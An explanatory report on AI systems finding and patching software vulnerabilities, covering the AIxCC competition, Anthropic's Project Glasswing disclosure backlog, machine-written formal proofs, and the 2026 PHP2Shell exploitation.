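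Some of the rejected patches treated the symptom instead of the cause. Where a flaw made a program loop forever, the agents often just capped the number of loops. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but missed another. Some changed what the program did. One patch to libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and the project's tests didn't detect the error.

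The best-scoring competition systems did better than the two agents. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were incorrect. Shellphish had no incorrect patches, but it submitted only 11, after fuzzing each patched program for five minutes to look for remaining problems. The comparison is rough, since the teams could hold back patches they doubted. Even so, an error rate of one in five or six means someone who understands the code still has to read each patch before users get it.

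### The limits of synthetic flaws

Writing their own flaws helped the organizers avoid testing language models on well-known vulnerabilities, whose fixes the models may have seen in training and could repeat from memory. It also gave the organizers a known total number of flaws, which they needed to calculate a success rate.

But nobody knows the total number of flaws in real software, and the 86% doesn't show what share of them the systems would find, because many of the synthetic flaws were easy to find. The organizers designed most of those in Wireshark and two other projects to test patching more than discovery, and a few flaws were artificial backdoors with a telltale "flag" label that a patch could delete. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have placed in the top three.

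The tasks also resembled some kinds of defensive work more than others. Thirty of the 63 flaws were in code changes of 163 to 1,407 lines, so finding them was fairly similar to checking new code before release. Searching millions of lines of old code is harder. Every scored project also already had harnesses and build instructions, which someone has to write for software that lacks them.

The final also did not include attackers or users who had to install patches. The 45-minute average covers the time until a system submitted a patch. At the awards ceremony, Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of health and human services, said that patching a vulnerability in health care can take an average of 491 days, CyberScoop reported. Writing patches faster would shorten only the first part of that time.

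The competition's generous cloud budgets made the systems harder to use afterwards. Trail of Bits said Buttercup could run on a laptop, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) judged all seven released systems "largely unusable" outside their original teams, because each depended on competition infrastructure that no longer existed.

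## What has happened in real software since

The AIxCC systems left a list of suspected flaws in real projects that needed checking before volunteers spent time on them. OpenSSF, the competition's open-source adviser, brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which organizes security reviews, and OSTIF gave the testing to the firm Ada Logics. According to Woeste in *Hack to the Future*, Ada Logics reproduced all 27 suspected flaws, in projects that included the file-transfer tool cURL.

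That total is higher than DARPA's or Zhang and colleagues' count of real flaws, but some of the 27 did not matter for security. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library that reads Microsoft Office files, warn programmers to expect any kind of error when it opens a document, so they don't treat an error alone as a vulnerability. Some projects had changed the faulty code before Ada Logics tested it. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already found one of the flaws, but the affected project had not fixed it. Woeste, who works for OSTIF, does not say how many of the 27 were both new and dangerous. She suggests that the systems check what a project counts as a security flaw before reporting to it.

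Several teams went on to search other software. FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers had fixed 36 of them when Woeste wrote. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine of the 25. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 22, more than half of them in the Linux kernel and related components. Nobody had planted these flaws, which answers one doubt about the final, but the counts don't provide a success rate.

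OpenSSF has set up a Cyber Reasoning Systems group to develop the tools and help projects use them. The group hosts FuzzingBrain and OSS-CRS. Chin and colleagues described the OSS-CRS framework in the same paper in which they called the released systems largely unusable. Team Atlanta made its 25 finds with OSS-CRS, so the technology can work without the competition's infrastructure, at least for people who know it well.

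Taesoo Kim, a Georgia Tech professor on Team Atlanta, has since moved to Microsoft with several teammates. There they built a flaw-finding system code-named MDASH, which he described in the Microsoft interview *From research to reality*. MDASH has more than 100 specialized AI agents, each looking for one kind of flaw, because Kim found that a model told to look for everything gets distracted. A general-purpose agent still finds more than half of the flaws, though mostly shallow ones.

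Agents then debate each finding. One plays a developer who insists the behavior is intentional, and another argues that an attacker could use it. This deals with the kind of false alarm that Apache POI's maintainers would reject. Finally, MDASH tries to produce an input that triggers the flaw, as the AIxCC systems did. Kim said Microsoft's developers now run such scans before certain releases. He also wants the system to build working attacks so his team can test whether a patch stops them.

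Kim said everything his team had done at Microsoft drew on AIxCC. The interview is good evidence that a large company adopted the winners' ideas, but he gave no count of flaws found or fixed. He also said AI still struggles with side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as how long a calculation takes, and with code that departs from a formal specification.

### After someone writes the patch

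After a maintainer reviews a patch and publishes a new release, companies that build the software into their own products have to issue updates too. Someone then has to install the update on each machine. Until then, anyone who finds the flaw can exploit it, and AI tools make it more likely that someone will find it.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers working by hand would find 15. Attackers and defenders then both get AI tools, which find the same 80 flaws. If defenders install fixes for only 30 of these, the program has fewer flaws than before, but attackers know of 50 they can use, more than three times as many as they would have found by hand.

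A better search tool would not help the defenders here. Even if they found all 100 flaws, fixing only 30 of the attackers' 80 would leave the same 50 open. Fixing 60 would leave only 20 open. Defenders could also gain from having the tool first, as long as they used the extra time to install fixes.

The example favors defenders in one way, because every fix removes a flaw that attackers have found. If the two sides' tools found different flaws, defenders would use some of their 30 fixes on flaws attackers had missed, and more than 50 flaws would stay open to attack.

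### The backlog in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic wanted them to secure important software before attackers had similar models. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

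Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and fixes for these came much more slowly. The table shows the totals from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard for November 2, 2026. They cover its own open-source scans with several Claude models and exclude what partners found in their own code.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
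| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, a much lower share than the 30 out of 80 in the invented example. Even that comparison makes the real figures look better than they are, because the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, and many users may not have installed it. However, some of the reports may be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside review.

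By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The November total includes less serious flaws and many new reports, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that maintainers were catching up.

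Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's claims with its published records about five months into the project. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If the maintainers are right, part of the backlog is less urgent than it looks. He also found that the dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, while the detailed ledger listed only 202. Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws in November after finding many duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard*.

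In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier had objected more broadly that almost none of the flaws in the May figures had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic now publishes details once a flaw's disclosure period ends, so outsiders can check some of its claims. Most of the findings remain secret, which is hard to avoid while the flaws are unpatched.

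Organizations that control their own code have patched vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects. Anthropic reported that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the difference largely to ownership, since a company can fix its own code while open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers. This supports Bulazel's example of a router manufacturer using AI on its own source code, but it doesn't show that the manufacturer's customers would install the fixes.

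The AIxCC teams' results suggest that the number of reports also matters. FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta found 87 flaws between them, rather than thousands, and maintainers had fixed 45. A group that wants maintainers to act on its reports may do better to send fewer, with proofs and good patches attached.

### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic argued that restricting Mythos Preview would give the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage" through early access. In the long run, it expected developers to use such models to catch flaws before release, making software much safer. It was less optimistic about the period before then, when AI finds flaws faster than people patch them.

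The advantage lasts only while attackers lack similar tools, and Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as its own. Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he was right, attackers would not have needed to wait for Mythos, and partners had less of a head start than Anthropic believed. Partners could still gain from organized access and help with checking reports.

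There was already evidence that the same model could help with attacks. Anthropic noted in May that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. By October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) was arguing that AI could "easily" find and exploit software bugs and that standard defenses were no longer sufficient. It proposed preventing more flaws instead of relying on patches.

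### Proofs in place of patches

Coker had praised formal methods as a way to eliminate flaws before release, so that they never join the backlog, but the proofs usually took experts years to write. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), so they already had test harnesses. A fuzzer runs a harness on as many inputs as time allows, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and a machine testing a million a second would need about 38 billion years to try them all.

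A proof avoids this limit because it is based on reasoning about the code rather than running it. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs establish that, on any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test programs will exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check. Anthropic said Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Language models are well suited to this work because a small, reliable program can check a proof automatically. A year earlier, Kleppmann had argued in *Prediction* (2025) that a model's mistakes would do little harm, since the checker would reject a bad proof and make the model try again. Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed that patches have no equally reliable check.

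The proofs still leave a lot of software uncovered. They apply to 239 entry points, where the test programs feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also assume a modeled computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux, while most personal computers and servers use other processors. When programmers change the code, someone has to show that the proof still holds.

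Software can also be insecure without crashing. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would have let an attacker forge certificates and set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. A program can accept a forged certificate and then exit normally, so a proof that it never crashes would not rule out such a flaw. People would still have to specify exactly which certificates the program should accept, and Claude could then help prove that it accepts no others.

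### The race to patch PHP

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 it had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the reported problems, a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at a specific moment, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team suspected that an attacker could use this but knew of no practical way to do so.

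The team came up with several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team worked by consensus and could not settle on one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation later called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed both the decision process and a shortage of people. A tool that drafts patches quickly would not have solved this problem, because the team already had several fixes to choose from.

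AI-assisted research made the decision urgent. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI program, reported that an outsider could use the memory flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Since two groups of defenders found the flaw almost at once, skilled attackers could plausibly have found it too. PHP's developers made the fix their top priority, but 71 days passed before they released it to the public, along with a fix for a second critical flaw.

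Part of that time went into getting fixes to the largest web hosts before attackers could learn the details, as Whittaker (2026) describes in *PHP had a rough week for security*. On October 20, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, and the project brought its release forward to the next day, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). Attackers had already begun trying to exploit the two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, on October 17, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Whittaker thought that some attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

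The wave of hacked websites that many people expected did not come at first. Whittaker credited the early fixes for large hosts, and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, added the flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until that Thursday to patch them. Greig (2026) points out in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that the listing did not prove anyone had broken in, because CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation. Two days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks.

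The most serious allegation came from Dream, an Israeli security company, which said that attackers probably linked to China had taken over 25 servers, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), Dream found AI coding and scanning tools on the attackers' systems and signs that AI had helped write their scripts. This is reasonable evidence that they used AI, but it doesn't show how much they depended on it. The targeted firewalls ran an older version of PHP than any the project had just patched, so their owners had to rely on the manufacturer for a fix.

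By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security field had overreacted. The known damage was small for flaws in such common software, partly thanks to defenders. But at the end of October, Whittaker had warned that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched.

Between July 1 and the October release, PHP's maintainers published 15 vulnerabilities and also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helped them check and group the reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch. Two days after the October release, details of another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code became public. On November 19, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the project was still preparing the fix.
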